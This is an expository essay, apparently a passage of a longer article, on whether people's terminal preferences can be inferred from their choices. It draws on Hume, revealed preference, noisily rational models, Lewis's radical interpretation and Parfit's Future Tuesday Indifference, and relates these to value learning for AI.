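# Inferring terminal preferences from behaviour: the problem of arbitrary ends and how value-learning methods respond

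## Terminal preferences, choices and the assumptions that link them

A terminal preference is a preference for something for its own sake, whereas an instrumental preference is a preference for something because it leads to something else. Philosophers have long argued about what, if anything, could justify a terminal preference. Economists and computer scientists ask the more practical question of whether an observer can infer a person's terminal preferences from that person's choices. The answer is important for value learning, which is any method by which a machine estimates what people want or value from evidence and acts on the estimate. People have wants they can give no reason for, and they also make mistakes, and the two can look exactly the same to an observer.

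### Where the reasons run out

In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man answers that he wants to keep his health, and that he wants health because sickness is painful, but he can give no reason for hating pain. He might instead say that he needs his health for work, that he works for money, and that money buys pleasure, but he can give no further reason for wanting pleasure. Hume argued that reasons cannot go back for ever, so something must be "desirable on its own account".

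An observer who watches the man jog sees only the first link. The man may jog because he fears pain, loves pleasure, or both, or simply because he likes jogging. One way to probe this is to see whether his preference changes when his beliefs do, because an instrumental preference, unlike a terminal one, depends on a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives the example of someone who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities. If she stops believing this, she may well stop caring which toothpaste she buys, unless she also wants fluoride for its own sake.

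Followers of Hume conclude that a preference can be criticised as irrational only if it rests on a false belief or conflicts with the person's other preferences. Critics reply that some preferences are themselves a kind of belief, or that a preference can fail by the person's own standards, as when a smoker wishes they did not want to smoke. An observer can try to discover a person's ends without settling whether those ends can be wrong.

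### What "arbitrary" can mean

Calling a want "arbitrary" can mean several things. Sometimes it means that the want has no justification, so that the person, asked why, has nothing to add. Hume's example, the hatred of pain, is arbitrary in this sense, though it sounds strange to call it that. Sometimes it means that the want is contingent and could easily have been otherwise, as with a football supporter who would have cheered for another club if born two streets away. A want can be arbitrary in one of these senses but not the other. Hatred of pain has no further justification but is hardly an accident of upbringing, while a nurse who chose the job after a chance conversation may have excellent reasons for wanting to do it.

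"Arbitrary" can also mean unreasonable. Hume thought that no ultimate end is unreasonable, and wrote in the *Treatise* that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. Many readers find this hard to accept. Adrian Piper, in *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, thinks it is easy to find final ends that seem irrational in some further sense that nobody has yet explained. Piper's examples include John Rawls's man who wants nothing more than to count blades of grass, and Howard Hughes in his last years, drugged and alone in a dark room with his old movies.

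Other wants have a gerrymandered object, one whose boundary follows no line that people would naturally draw. Someone might want pistachio ice cream on prime-numbered dates and vanilla on all others. The grass-counter's end is not gerrymandered, since "blades of grass" is a natural category. Gerrymandered objects are a particular problem for an observer, because the odd boundary may fall among cases nobody has observed yet. For example, a customer who always wants pistachio orders the same thing today as one who wants pistachio until the end of next year and vanilla after that.

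For the purposes of inference, a terminal preference is arbitrary if no further reason supports it and it could just as well have had a different object. Arbitrary preferences need not be unreasonable or have artificially defined objects, and most are ordinary.

### Having no reason and leaving no evidence

A taste for pistachio over vanilla is about as basic as a preference gets. The person who has it cannot justify it, but it is easy to detect. Suppose a customer knows both flavours, both are available at the same price, and she is free to order either. If she had no preference and chose as if by tossing a coin, the chance of her ordering pistachio on ten visits out of ten would be about one in a thousand. Her choices are evidence of the preference because it causes them, and it can do so even if nothing justifies it.

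So arbitrary ends are not inherently hidden. Inferring them becomes difficult when, unlike in the example, the person doesn't know her options or can't pick what she wants. The observer then has to decide how much of her behaviour reflects her ends and how much reflects error.

If a man in a café spoons salt into his coffee, almost anyone would say that he mistook it for sugar, partly because salty coffee is such a strange thing to want. But if any end at all is allowed, that strangeness no longer gives an observer a reason to prefer "he wanted sugar and slipped" to "he wanted salt and got it". (Whether some wants are too strange for anyone to ascribe is a separate dispute.) The observer can still see whether he grimaces, whether he asks for a fresh cup, and whether he reaches for the same jar the next day once someone has labelled it. But the observer has lost one way of telling an odd end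 from a mistake, which people use all the time, mostly without noticing.

### Revealed preference

The simplest link from choice to want comes from the economist Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 set out to free the theory of consumer behaviour "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in Alan Isaac's course notes at American University). In his approach, now called revealed preference, a person who picks X when Y is also on offer reveals that X is at least as good as Y to them. Choices must be consistent to form a ranking. The usual condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that someone who picks X when Y is available never picks Y and leaves X from another set of options containing both.

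Politeness can lead people to break this rule. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest named Erna can have the last apple in the bowl or nothing, and she takes nothing. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. Her choices suggest that she prefers nothing to an apple and also an apple to nothing. The obvious fix is to describe her option as "taking the last apple", which is different from taking an apple when there is other fruit. That is surely right about Erna, but allowing such redescriptions in general is risky. If the descriptions are fine enough, no option appears in two different menus, and then no pattern of choice can count as inconsistent. The axiom can rule out patterns of choice only if somebody has already decided which differences between options a person could sensibly care about.

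Choices also depend on beliefs, which makes preferences harder to infer. Choosing between two sweets may show a preference between them quite directly. Choosing a university course depends on what the student thinks it will lead to, and a record of the choice does not separate what the student wants from what they expect. Some economists do not see this as a problem, because they take preferences to be nothing more than patterns of choice. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, call that view behaviourism and argue against it. They defend mentalism, the view that preferences, like electrons, are real phenomena that observers infer from their effects. The disagreement matters a lot for terminal preferences. If a preference is only a summary of behaviour, there is no further fact for an observer to get wrong, and the theory cannot distinguish wanting salt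 from mistaking it for sugar.

### The stairs and the lift

A woman who works on the fourth floor takes the stairs most mornings, although the lift beside them works. Researchers who infer wants from behaviour would describe her as follows.

The *state* is her situation at a given moment: which floor she is on, whether she is carrying anything, whether she is late. Her *actions* are the stairs and the lift. Her *policy* is the rule that says what she does in each state, and it can include chances, such as "empty-handed, stairs nine times in ten". A *reward function* gives a number $r(s,a)$ to each action $a$ in each state $s$ and stands for what she wants. Since actions have consequences, the total value of an action also counts what comes later:

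$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

Here $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to the new state $s'$, $V(s')$ is the value of continuing from that state, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts future value. The two terms roughly match Hume's distinction. If she climbs the stairs because she enjoys climbing, the first term is high. If she climbs for her health, the value comes from the second term, through the healthier states that climbing leads to.

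The *planner* is the process that turns her reward function into her policy, including any errors and biases. A *decomposition* of the observed policy is a planner and a reward function that together produce it. Her policy of taking the stairs each morning has many decompositions. She may like climbing stairs and act sensibly on that preference. She may want to reach her desk quickly and wrongly believe that the lift is slow. Or she may have formed the habit last year, when the lift was out of order, and it no longer serves anything she wants.

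To get from policy back to reward, an observer has to assume something about the planner. A perfect planner is too strict an assumption. As Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out, a perfect maximiser does the same thing every time in the same state unless two actions tie exactly, so a single unexplained ride in the lift would sink the model. The usual replacement is a *noisily rational* or Boltzmann-rational planner, which chooses better options more often. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use it as a common model for many kinds of human feedback to robots, from demonstrations to switching the robot off. For her choice in state $s$ it gives

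$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliable she is. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), choice is completely random when $\beta$ is zero and approaches perfect optimality as $\beta$ grows without limit.

If she takes the stairs rather than the lift nine times in ten, the odds are 9 to 1, so $\beta$ times the gap in value between the two must equal the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. She could be a reliable chooser ($\beta = 1$) with a gap of 2.2, or an erratic one ($\beta = 0.1$) with a gap of 22, so we can't tell from her choices alone how strongly she prefers the stairs.

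A subtler problem is that the formula fits several explanations of the tenth morning equally well. Economists tend to read it as describing someone who always does what is best for her, given passing circumstances that the observer cannot see, such as a sore knee. Many machine-learning researchers read it as describing someone who values varying her choices. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that both models generate exactly the same data when their scales are suitably matched. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula from a third model, in which a person settles for choices that are, on average, close enough to the best. So the lift ride could have been the right decision that day, variety for its own sake, or a small lapse, and only the lapse involves anything like a mistake.

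### When the assumptions fail

Noisy rationality allows for mistakes, but it assumes that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. People also err in predictable directions. Someone who badly wants to be fit may take the lift every day because the effort of climbing the stairs comes now and the benefit comes later. An observer who assumes she is noisily rational and gives the future the usual weight will conclude that she cares little about fitness. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that treating a short-sighted person as noisily rational leads to poor estimates of what the person wants. This is a case of *misspecification*, where the assumed link between wants and behaviour differs from the true one. Laidlaw and Dragan argue in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) that if a model cannot explain what people do even when the reward is known, it cannot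 recover the right reward from what they do.

A reward function that fits a person's behaviour well may still not be their own if the model linking preferences to choices is wrong. Under the noisily rational model, some reward function explains any policy that leaves every action some chance, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes. The observer can also be wrong about which options the person had. If the lift was broken, taking the stairs isn't evidence that the person likes stairs. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, concludes that choices reveal payoffs only relative to assumptions about what people could do, what they knew, what their actions led to and what random influences there were.

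Watching someone for longer does not necessarily reveal her terminal preferences. Suppose one woman takes the stairs because she loves climbing them, another takes them because she wrongly thinks the lift is slow, and their records of behaviour would be identical however long they ran. A helper ought to leave the first alone and tell the second about the lift. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof that any procedure using only such a record must be wrong at least half the time in at least one of the two cases. The procedure receives the same input in both cases, so its probabilities of answering correctly in each add up to at most one. To tell the cases apart, one can ask the woman, if her answers are reliable, or post the lift's actual speed and see what she does next. One can also add assumptions, and some are unavoidable because behaviour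 alone cannot determine a reward function when nothing is assumed about the planner.

### Predicting, imitating and recovering ends

Many uses of behavioural data do not require inferring preferences. A building manager who wants to know how busy the lift will be needs only a prediction, such as that an office worker will take the stairs nine times in ten. A games studio that wants a lifelike office worker needs only an imitation, which a program can learn by copying what people do in each state. Rawat and Rust observe that neither summarising nor imitating behaviour requires the assumption that people are rational. Recovering preferences requires either that assumption or some other account of the planner.

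The extra assumption lets researchers predict behaviour under conditions nobody has yet seen and judge whether people would be better off. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied too little for past data to show the effect of a lower one. In work that Rawat and Rust describe, economists estimated Danish drivers' preferences from how they bought and traded cars under the high tax, then simulated other rates. In the simulations, combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol left most citizens better off, raised total revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Google Maps similarly inferred from 110 million trips how travellers trade time against distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of its routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

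Neither project had to identify anyone's terminal preferences. Few people want a flat road for its own sake, but a route planner can treat the dislike of hills as if it were terminal, because the reasons behind it are unlikely to change between trips. Treating preferences this way gets riskier as a machine acts more widely and changes more of the conditions under which people made their choices.

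*Ambitious value learning* does not take this shortcut. The essay sequence *Value Learning* describes the aim of this approach as giving an AI the correct utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, so as to avoid catastrophe. The hope is that a machine more capable than people could then pursue what they care about better than they can. Imitation cannot do this because it copies people's mistakes. If the woman on the stairs climbs only because she is wrong about the lift, a machine that imitates her perfectly will climb too. A machine that took climbing to be her end might do worse and plan more stairs into her day. To help her, a machine has to work out that she wanted to reach her desk sooner, which requires knowing which part of her policy was the error.

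## Wanting a saucer of mud: whether an interpreter may rule out strange ends

An observer would find it easier to tell errors from ends if there were some things that nobody could want. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that there are. Suppose a man says he wants a saucer of mud, and when asked what for, answers that he just wants it. Anscombe thought this answer gives his listeners nothing to understand. According to *On Desiring the Desirable* (1981), her view is that a person must see what he wants "under the aspect of some good", and the good must be a real one. If the man thinks mud will cure his eczema, his want makes sense even if he is wrong, because health is a real good. But he can't pick any feature he likes, such as being brown, and declare that it makes mud worth having.

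Anscombe meant her demand to exclude only someone who gets no pleasure from mud, expects no benefit from it, and sees nothing else good in it, but still wants it. A man who enjoys the feel of wet mud meets the demand, since pleasure is a form of good, and so does a man who likes salt in his coffee. Anscombe did not require reasons to go on for ever, so she would have accepted Hume's jogger, whose reasons stop at pain and pleasure.

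Lenman (2005) argues in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah* that even wanting a saucer of mud is intelligible. Lenman traces the puzzle to grammar. Someone who says "I want a fish" in a restaurant wants to eat one, and someone who says it on a river bank, rod in hand, wants to catch one. Listeners complete the sentence from what they know about people. They can't complete "I want a saucer of mud" because nobody knows what people usually do with one. If the speaker says instead that he wants someone to bring him a saucer of mud and place it in his hands, they know exactly what he wants, which is why they can conclude that he is weird.

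Lenman thinks Anscombe failed to distinguish two kinds of unintelligibility. If a passenger asks for the most uncomfortable seat on the plane, we may not see why anyone would want it, but we understand what he is asking for. Lenman grants that people nearly always want things for some recognisably attractive feature, but this may be only a fact about what humans tend to like. If so, an observer can use it to predict what people will want, but not to show that other wants are impossible.

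The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a similar case, a man with an urge to turn on radios. He doesn't want to listen to them and doesn't care whether they are tuned to a station. Quinn concluded that a bare urge cannot make sense of an action without some judgement that the action is worthwhile. Lenman replies that a single disconnected urge is a poor test. If the man expects to enjoy the music, wants to enjoy himself later, and fears that he would come to regret a joyless life, then turning on the radio makes sense. Lenman has added only more desires and the beliefs that go with them. Connected desires also leave more evidence. A man who wants music will tune the radio and stay in the room, whereas Quinn's man will switch on a hissing radio and walk away.

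If strange ends are impossible rather than just rare, an observer who reasons with probabilities must give them probability zero, which no evidence can raise. An observer who accepted Anscombe's ban would therefore have to conclude that the man with the mud was confused or lying, however many years he kept it up. Lenman's argument seems enough to justify a small positive probability instead, though it does not show that anyone has such a want.

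### Finding Karl's beliefs and desires

The saucer of mud appears again in the work of David Lewis, who asked how the physical facts about a person settle what the person believes and wants. In his problem, known as radical interpretation, an interpreter has to work out the beliefs and desires of Karl, an ordinary human being. The interpreter knows every physical fact about Karl, including his surroundings, his history and what he would do in other circumstances, but nothing about his mind or what his words mean. Lewis was less interested in how anyone might work these out than in what makes it true that Karl has one set of beliefs and desires rather than another. The problem still matters to real observers, who will always have far less data than Lewis's interpreter. If all the physical facts leave a question about Karl's ends open, no record of his behaviour can settle it.

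*Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott 2023) explains and defends Lewis's two-part solution. *Principles of fit* describe how beliefs and desires normally respond to evidence and cause behaviour. *Principles of humanity* describe what sorts of things people tend to believe and desire.

Lewis gave a simplified model of fit in 1983. It starts with possible worlds, which are complete ways that everything might be. A function $P$ gives each world a probability and captures what Karl would believe before he had any evidence. A function $U$ gives each world a number for how much Karl values it for its own sake, so $U$ stands for his terminal preferences. When Karl receives evidence $e$, he rules out the worlds in which $e$ is false and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to one. The value to him of an action $b$ is then the average of $U$ over the remaining worlds in which he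 does $b$, weighted by their probabilities:

$$V(b \mid e) = \sum_{w} P(w \mid b, e)\, U(w)$$

$P$ and $U$ *rationalise* an action if no alternative has a higher value by this formula. They *fit* Karl if, whatever evidence he might receive, he would then do something they rationalise.

The phrase "might receive" matters because it includes inputs the agent never actually receives. In Elliott's example, Karl is afraid of clowns, so he would run away if he saw red noses and silly shoes. If the circus never comes to town, he never runs, and a complete record of his life contains no trace of the fear. An interpreter who knows what Karl would do can still detect it.

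Lewis did not think that real people maximise expected value. Elliott stresses that, for Lewis, ordinary psychology treats people as only rational enough to make sense of, so the best interpretation of Karl need not be the one that makes him as rational as possible. An interpreter who explained every slip as clever pursuit of some unusual goal would be mistaken. This is sensible, but it means the interpreter needs some idea of how much error to expect before deciding what Karl wants.

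### Different minds, same choices

Lewis believed that fit alone would leave Karl's beliefs and desires far from settled, and Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, shows why with a numerical example. It uses three worlds in which Karl does and senses exactly the same things. They differ only in matters that never affect him, such as what happens on a distant planet after his death. Here are two interpretations of what Karl thinks and feels about them.

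| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation A: probability | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Interpretation A: value | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Interpretation B: probability | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Interpretation B: value | 7 | 7 | 5 |

Both interpretations give the three worlds a total probability of 0.6. The average value under A is (0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.3 × 9) / 0.6, which is 7, and the average under B is (0.3 × 7 + 0.3 × 7) / 0.6, which is also 7. Since nothing Karl does or senses ever separates the three worlds, each of his options includes either all of them or none of them. A and B therefore assign the same value to every option he will ever have, whatever evidence he receives, and predict the same choices. Yet under A, Karl thinks World 3 is the most likely of the three and likes it best, while under B he is certain that it won't happen and likes it least.

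Elliott warns against hoping that an interpreter could escape the problem by observing Karl in more detail, so that fewer worlds look alike. Lewis's argument shows that Karl's evidence and choices cannot settle his attitudes to matters that never affect them, but it doesn't show that they settle his attitudes to everything else.

The trick works because an interpreter can change Karl's beliefs and adjust his values to compensate, much as one can offset a change in a planner with a change in the reward function. Some of the resulting interpretations are bizarre. In one that the philosopher Robert Williams devised, a person gives almost no credence to anything beyond his immediate surroundings and cares about nothing beyond them. On such a reading, a man who leaves money to his grandchildren might care only about the moment of signing the will. This is obviously wrong, but it still fits his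 behaviour.

### The presumption against mud

The principles of humanity are meant to exclude it by directing the interpreter to prefer attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who had lived Karl's life. Elliott quotes Lewis, who in 1994 accepted that there is no disputing about tastes but added that "a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible". "Bedrock" here means much the same as "terminal". Lewis also set limits on what people find plausible before they have any evidence, and on how gerrymandered the objects of their wants can be. His example of a gerrymandered object is a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case a life that lasts an even number of weeks.

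Lewis's position was milder than Anscombe's, though the word "unintelligible" sounds like her. He described the limits as presumptions that can be overturned, and Elliott reads them mainly as a way of breaking ties between interpretations that fit equally well. So an interpreter should not ascribe a craving for mud when "he wants to pot a plant" explains the same behaviour. But suppose Karl turns down compost, pays good money for the mud, is unmoved when told it is useless, and does nothing with it once he has it. If every ordinary explanation now fits badly, there is no tie to break, and the interpreter may have to accept the craving.

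In practice there is nearly always another explanation, that Karl has an ordinary want and a very strange belief. He might be unshakeably convinced that the mud protects his family, which would fit his behaviour as well as the craving does. Lewis's presumptions cover strange beliefs as well as strange wants, so the interpreter has to decide which is stranger, but Lewis gave no scale for comparing them. As Elliott acknowledges, Lewis only sketched the principles of fit and said even less about the principles of humanity.

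It is also unclear who decides what is reasonable. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021), in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, point out that three charitable interpreters with different desires, beliefs and evidence will very probably interpret the same person in three different ways. A monk and a stockbroker, for example, might disagree about whether it is reasonable for a man to give away his house. Lewis could answer that the standard comes from what humans in general are like, which would settle the case of the mud but perhaps not that of the house.

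Lewis later put more weight on what humans in general are like. In *Philosophical Papers*, Lewis (1983) added postscripts to his original paper on the subject, saying that he had stated the problem too individualistically. He gave the example of a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. In this model, a certain hardware state counts as having the number 6099241494 stored in register 17, because of what that state normally does. Lewis thought that a faulty calculator in that state still has the number in register 17, even if the state has different effects in it. In the same way, Karl might want fame because he is in the state that is a desire for fame in most people, even if an interpreter who looked only at Karl would never have guessed it.

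This suggests a way to tell an odd end from a malfunction. If Karl reaches for mud while in the state that makes everyone else reach for chocolate, he wants chocolate and something has gone wrong. If he is in a different state that would make anybody reach for mud, he wants mud. But an observer can't identify these states from behaviour alone, and the method also requires people to be similar enough inside. Lewis conceded that humans might differ so much that the relevant comparison class contained only Karl and possible variants of him. He also accepted that where several schemes of interpretation tie for best and disagree, there is no fact about which of the conflicting wants Karl has.

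### Whether decision theory can do without the presumption

Decision theory appears to offer a way for an interpreter to find out what people want without first deciding which wants are reasonable. A *representation theorem* is a proof that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, or axioms, then some probability function and some utility function represent her as maximising expected value. If the theorem also showed that only one pair of functions could do this, an interpreter could work back from her choices to her preferences and then to her beliefs and desires, even if she wanted a saucer of mud.

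Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that none of the existing theorems can support this procedure. They assume that there is a fact about what a person, Karla, believes and wants, and they count interpretation as a success only if it finds that fact. They then argue that an interpreter who relies on the theorems faces a trilemma, because each theorem has at least one of these defects:

- *Underdetermination*: several conflicting interpretations of Karla's beliefs fit her preferences equally well.
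- *Inapplicability*: the axioms demand so much that no real person comes close to meeting them.
- *Inaccessibility*: the interpreter would need to know things about Karla's mind that the physical facts alone do not supply.

In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis used, preferences don't uniquely determine probabilities and values. Jeffrey treated preferences as attitudes to news. Karla prefers one proposition to another if she would rather learn that the first is true. A proposition that is bound to be true is no news, so its value is zero. Karla's preferences fix only the product of a proposition's probability and its value. An interpreter can therefore raise the probability and lower the value and still fit her preferences, as long as the products stay the same.

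Hattiangadi and Stefánsson illustrate this with two pieces of news that Karla would welcome. One is that it will snow in London in December 2020 and she will have a successful career. The other is the same except that it will snow in Copenhagen instead. Suppose she would be happier to learn the London news. The numbers below are illustrative.

| | London snow and career | Copenhagen snow and career |
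|---|---|---|
| First interpretation: probability × value | 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 |
| Second interpretation: probability × value | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 | 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.3 |

Both interpretations agree that Karla would prefer the London news. According to the first, she thinks that the Copenhagen news is more likely to be true, and according to the second, she thinks that the London news is. The second set of probabilities comes from the first by the rule

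$$q(X) = p(X) + c\, p(X)\, u(X)$$

with $c$ equal to 0.25. Other values of $c$ give other interpretations with the same preferences, within a range that keeps every probability between zero and one. The more probable and the more valuable the news, the more its probability can shift. Karla surely has a view about which city is likelier to get snow, but nothing in her preferences reveals it. The strength of her wants is uncertain too, since the London news is worth four times as much to her as the Copenhagen news on the first interpretation and only two and a half times as much on the second.

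The ambiguity about Karla's beliefs would disappear if there were no limit to how good things could get for her, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people are like that. They also consider three repairs that decision theorists have made for other purposes. Leonard Savage's theory yields unique probabilities, but only by assuming that Karla has preferences about acts that nobody could perform. Even a weakened version requires some act to have exactly the same consequence whether a meteorite soon wipes out humanity or humanity survives another 200,000 years. James Joyce's theory adds facts about which propositions Karla finds more probable, but these are part of what the interpreter was trying to discover. Richard Bradley's theory adds preferences between conditionals, such as "if it's chicken for dinner, there will be white wine" and "if it's beef, there will be beer". An interpreter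 can offer Karla chicken with wine or beef with beer, but it is hard to see what choice would show which *conditional* she would rather have true.

An interpreter needs axioms weak enough for ordinary people to satisfy but strong enough to leave only one interpretation. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think the prospects of finding them are bleak, though they do not claim to have ruled out every possible theory.

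### Elliott's defence of Lewis

Elliott agrees with much of this but denies that it is an objection to Lewis. Lewis thought that even choices and evidence together fall well short of fixing Karl's beliefs and desires, which is why his theory has principles of humanity. Elliott thinks the representation theorems support much the same conclusion, since they give a unique answer only under idealised conditions that real people don't meet.

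Elliott also rejects the step from choices to preferences. According to a common version of revealed preference, Karl prefers $p$ to $q$ if he would choose $p$ from just those two options. Suppose Karl is cycling along a two-lane path when he sees another cyclist coming towards him in his lane. He would most like to change lanes. Failing that, he would rather carry on and let the other cyclist go round him than stop. To check the second preference, an economist might imagine removing the option of changing lanes. But if Karl discovered that he couldn't change lanes, he might well suppose that the other cyclist couldn't either, and then he would stop. Removing an option gives Karl new evidence, so his choice from the shorter list doesn't show what he preferred when the list was longer. Lewis's theory avoids the problem because it is based on what Karl would do after learning various things,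 and takes account of what he would have learned.

Another objection to Lewis is that his argument is circular, because the interpreter can't judge whether Karl's beliefs are reasonable without already knowing what evidence Karl has, and evidence is itself mental. Elliott answers that experiences, beliefs, desires and intentions all constrain one another, so the interpreter solves for them together, like simultaneous equations, and doesn't have to settle Karl's evidence first.

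This is a persuasive reading of Lewis, but the two sides differ less than they appear to about inferring ends from behaviour. Both accept that choices, plus a modest assumption of rationality, leave a person's beliefs and desires undetermined. Only the principles of humanity might still narrow the possibilities enough, and Elliott's earlier paper admits that Lewis gave little argument that they would. An observer who treats every end as equally believable also gives up those principles.

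### Future Tuesday Indifference

An observer who grants that people can have strange ends may still think some of them irrational. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) gives the standard example. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care what will happen to him on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. He knows that Tuesday's pain will hurt as much as pain on any other day and that he will be the one who feels it. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

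Hume's followers would not criticise the man, since he makes no error of belief or reasoning. Parfit agreed with them about the likes and dislikes involved in bodily pleasure and pain, so he would not call a taste for pistachio irrational. But he argued that it is irrational to care less about one of two equally bad pains because it falls on one side of an arbitrary line in time.

Parfit gave other examples with the same structure. One man cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything after that, so he would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now. Another gives generously to flood victims who live less than a mile from his home and nothing to those a mile and a quarter away. These are crude versions of common attitudes, since most people care more about the near future and their own community.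 Parfit (1995) called Future Tuesday Indifference itself a "purely imaginary attitude to time".

Sharon Street defended the indifferent man in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). As Chappell (2009) describes her argument in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, Street distinguished two versions of the story. In one, the man's attitude changes at midnight, and on Tuesday he bitterly regrets what he arranged on Monday. He is then like a series of people at war with one another. In the other, the man, whom Chappell calls Indy, is indifferent to Tuesday's pain even while feeling it. Street suggested that Indy seems less irrational if we picture him in detail. He is calm about the pain, much as a Buddhist monk might be while walking on hot coals, so he may not really be suffering.

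Chappell replies that Indy no longer has the attitude in question. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice one day that pain had stopped bothering him and infer that it was Tuesday. So he is responding to a difference in how pain feels, and Tuesday is merely when that difference occurs. Anyone might prefer to schedule an operation for a day when the pain won't bother them.

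To isolate the strange attitude, Chappell imagines a machine that can produce any experience. Indy can choose moderate suffering on Wednesday or intense suffering on Tuesday. If he chooses Tuesday, the machine will make him believe it is Wednesday, so his usual calm won't protect him. If he chooses Wednesday, he isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses Tuesday, Chappell says, he was never as reasonable as he seemed.

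Chappell's argument does more to show what Indy's end is than to show that it is irrational. Choosing Tuesday would show that Indy disregards suffering because of the day it falls on. Street and Parfit disagree about whether that is irrational, and Chappell relies here on the intuition that it is. But the machine is a good example of how to investigate a strange end. It distinguishes between two explanations that make the same predictions about all of Indy's ordinary Tuesdays, and it requires no premise about which ends are sensible.

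A proof that an end was irrational would not show that nobody had it. An observer can discount an end because it is rare, and irrational ends may well be rare, but their rarity would need its own evidence about people. Whether the man would keep his indifference if he thought it over is a separate question.

Even a helper who correctly inferred what the man in Parfit's story wants on Monday would have to decide whether to act on that or on what he wants on Tuesday, which is different. Shemmer (2019), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, describes a three-way disagreement about such cases. Parfit and David Sobel think that future agony always gives a person a reason to prevent it now. Street and others think that it does so only if the person cares about it now. Shemmer thinks that future concerns count only sometimes, and that this varies from person to person.

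### Showing him the calendar

Suppose a clinic offers a man a very painful operation on Tuesday or a mildly painful one on Wednesday, with the same medical benefit, and he picks Tuesday. Perhaps he mistakenly thinks the mild operation is the one on Tuesday. Or perhaps he has the strange attitude Parfit imagined and doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays.

Before the man chooses, the observer gives a probability of 0.05 to a misread calendar and 0.001 to the odd end. Nearly all the remaining probability goes to the possibility that he has read the calendar correctly and dislikes pain on every day of the week, in which case he would have picked Wednesday. The misreading and the odd end predict his choice equally well, so the odds between them stay at 50 to 1 in favour of the misreading.

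The observer now shows him the calendar, points out which operation is on which day, and asks him to choose again. If he has the odd end, he will pick Tuesday again with probability 0.95. If he had misread the calendar, he will probably see his mistake, and the probability that he picks Tuesday again is only 0.05. Each repeat therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the odd end by 0.95/0.05, or 19. After one repeat, error is still ahead by about 2.6 to 1. After two, the odd end is ahead:

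$$\frac{P(\text{odd end} \mid \text{two repeats})}{P(\text{error} \mid \text{two repeats})} = \frac{0.001}{0.05} \times \left(\frac{0.95}{0.05}\right)^{2} = \frac{361}{50} \approx 7.2$$

If he had switched to Wednesday the first time he saw the calendar, the odds in favour of error would have been 950 to 1 instead of 50 to 1.

An observer who thought the odd end impossible would give it a starting probability of zero and would still attribute the choice to error after a hundred repeats. An observer with no presumption against strange ends would give both explanations the same starting probability and reach odds of 19 to 1 for the odd end after a single repeat. That observer learns faster in this case but does badly with most patients. If the original probabilities reflect how common the two conditions are, 50 out of every 51 people who pick Tuesday for one of these two reasons have misread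 the calendar. A clinic that took their first choice at face value would inflict a lot of pain on people who had only made a mistake about the date.

The example depends heavily on its list of possible errors. It assumes that the man can make only one kind of mistake, that seeing the calendar usually corrects it, and that each showing gives him a new chance to notice it. If he is too embarrassed to admit that he can't read the handwriting, the second repeat gives the observer very little new evidence. The example also leaves out ordinary reasons for choosing Tuesday, such as a daughter's wedding on Wednesday, and people like Indy, for whom pain on Tuesdays really is different.

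A stubborn error would be harder to tell apart from an odd end. Suppose the man falsely believes that the anaesthetist who works on Tuesdays is so skilled that he will feel nothing. Give this belief a starting probability of 0.002, and suppose that, like the odd end, it leads him to pick Tuesday again with probability 0.95, since the calendar has no information about anaesthetists. The false belief began twice as likely as the odd end and stays twice as likely however often he repeats his choice. After two repeats, the odds are still about 2 to 1 that he is making an error of one kind or the other rather than pursuing the odd end.

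The observer might learn more by introducing the man to Tuesday's anaesthetist, who can tell him how much the operation will hurt. If he then switches to Wednesday, he had the false belief. If he doesn't, the odd end becomes more likely, unless he doesn't believe the anaesthetist. The observer can keep testing for other possible mistakes, as long as some evidence would correct them. But if nothing would change the man's mind about the anaesthetist, he will choose just as he would if he had the odd end, and the observer can only ask whether such a strange belief is more likely than such a strange end.

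## One policy, any reward: Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result

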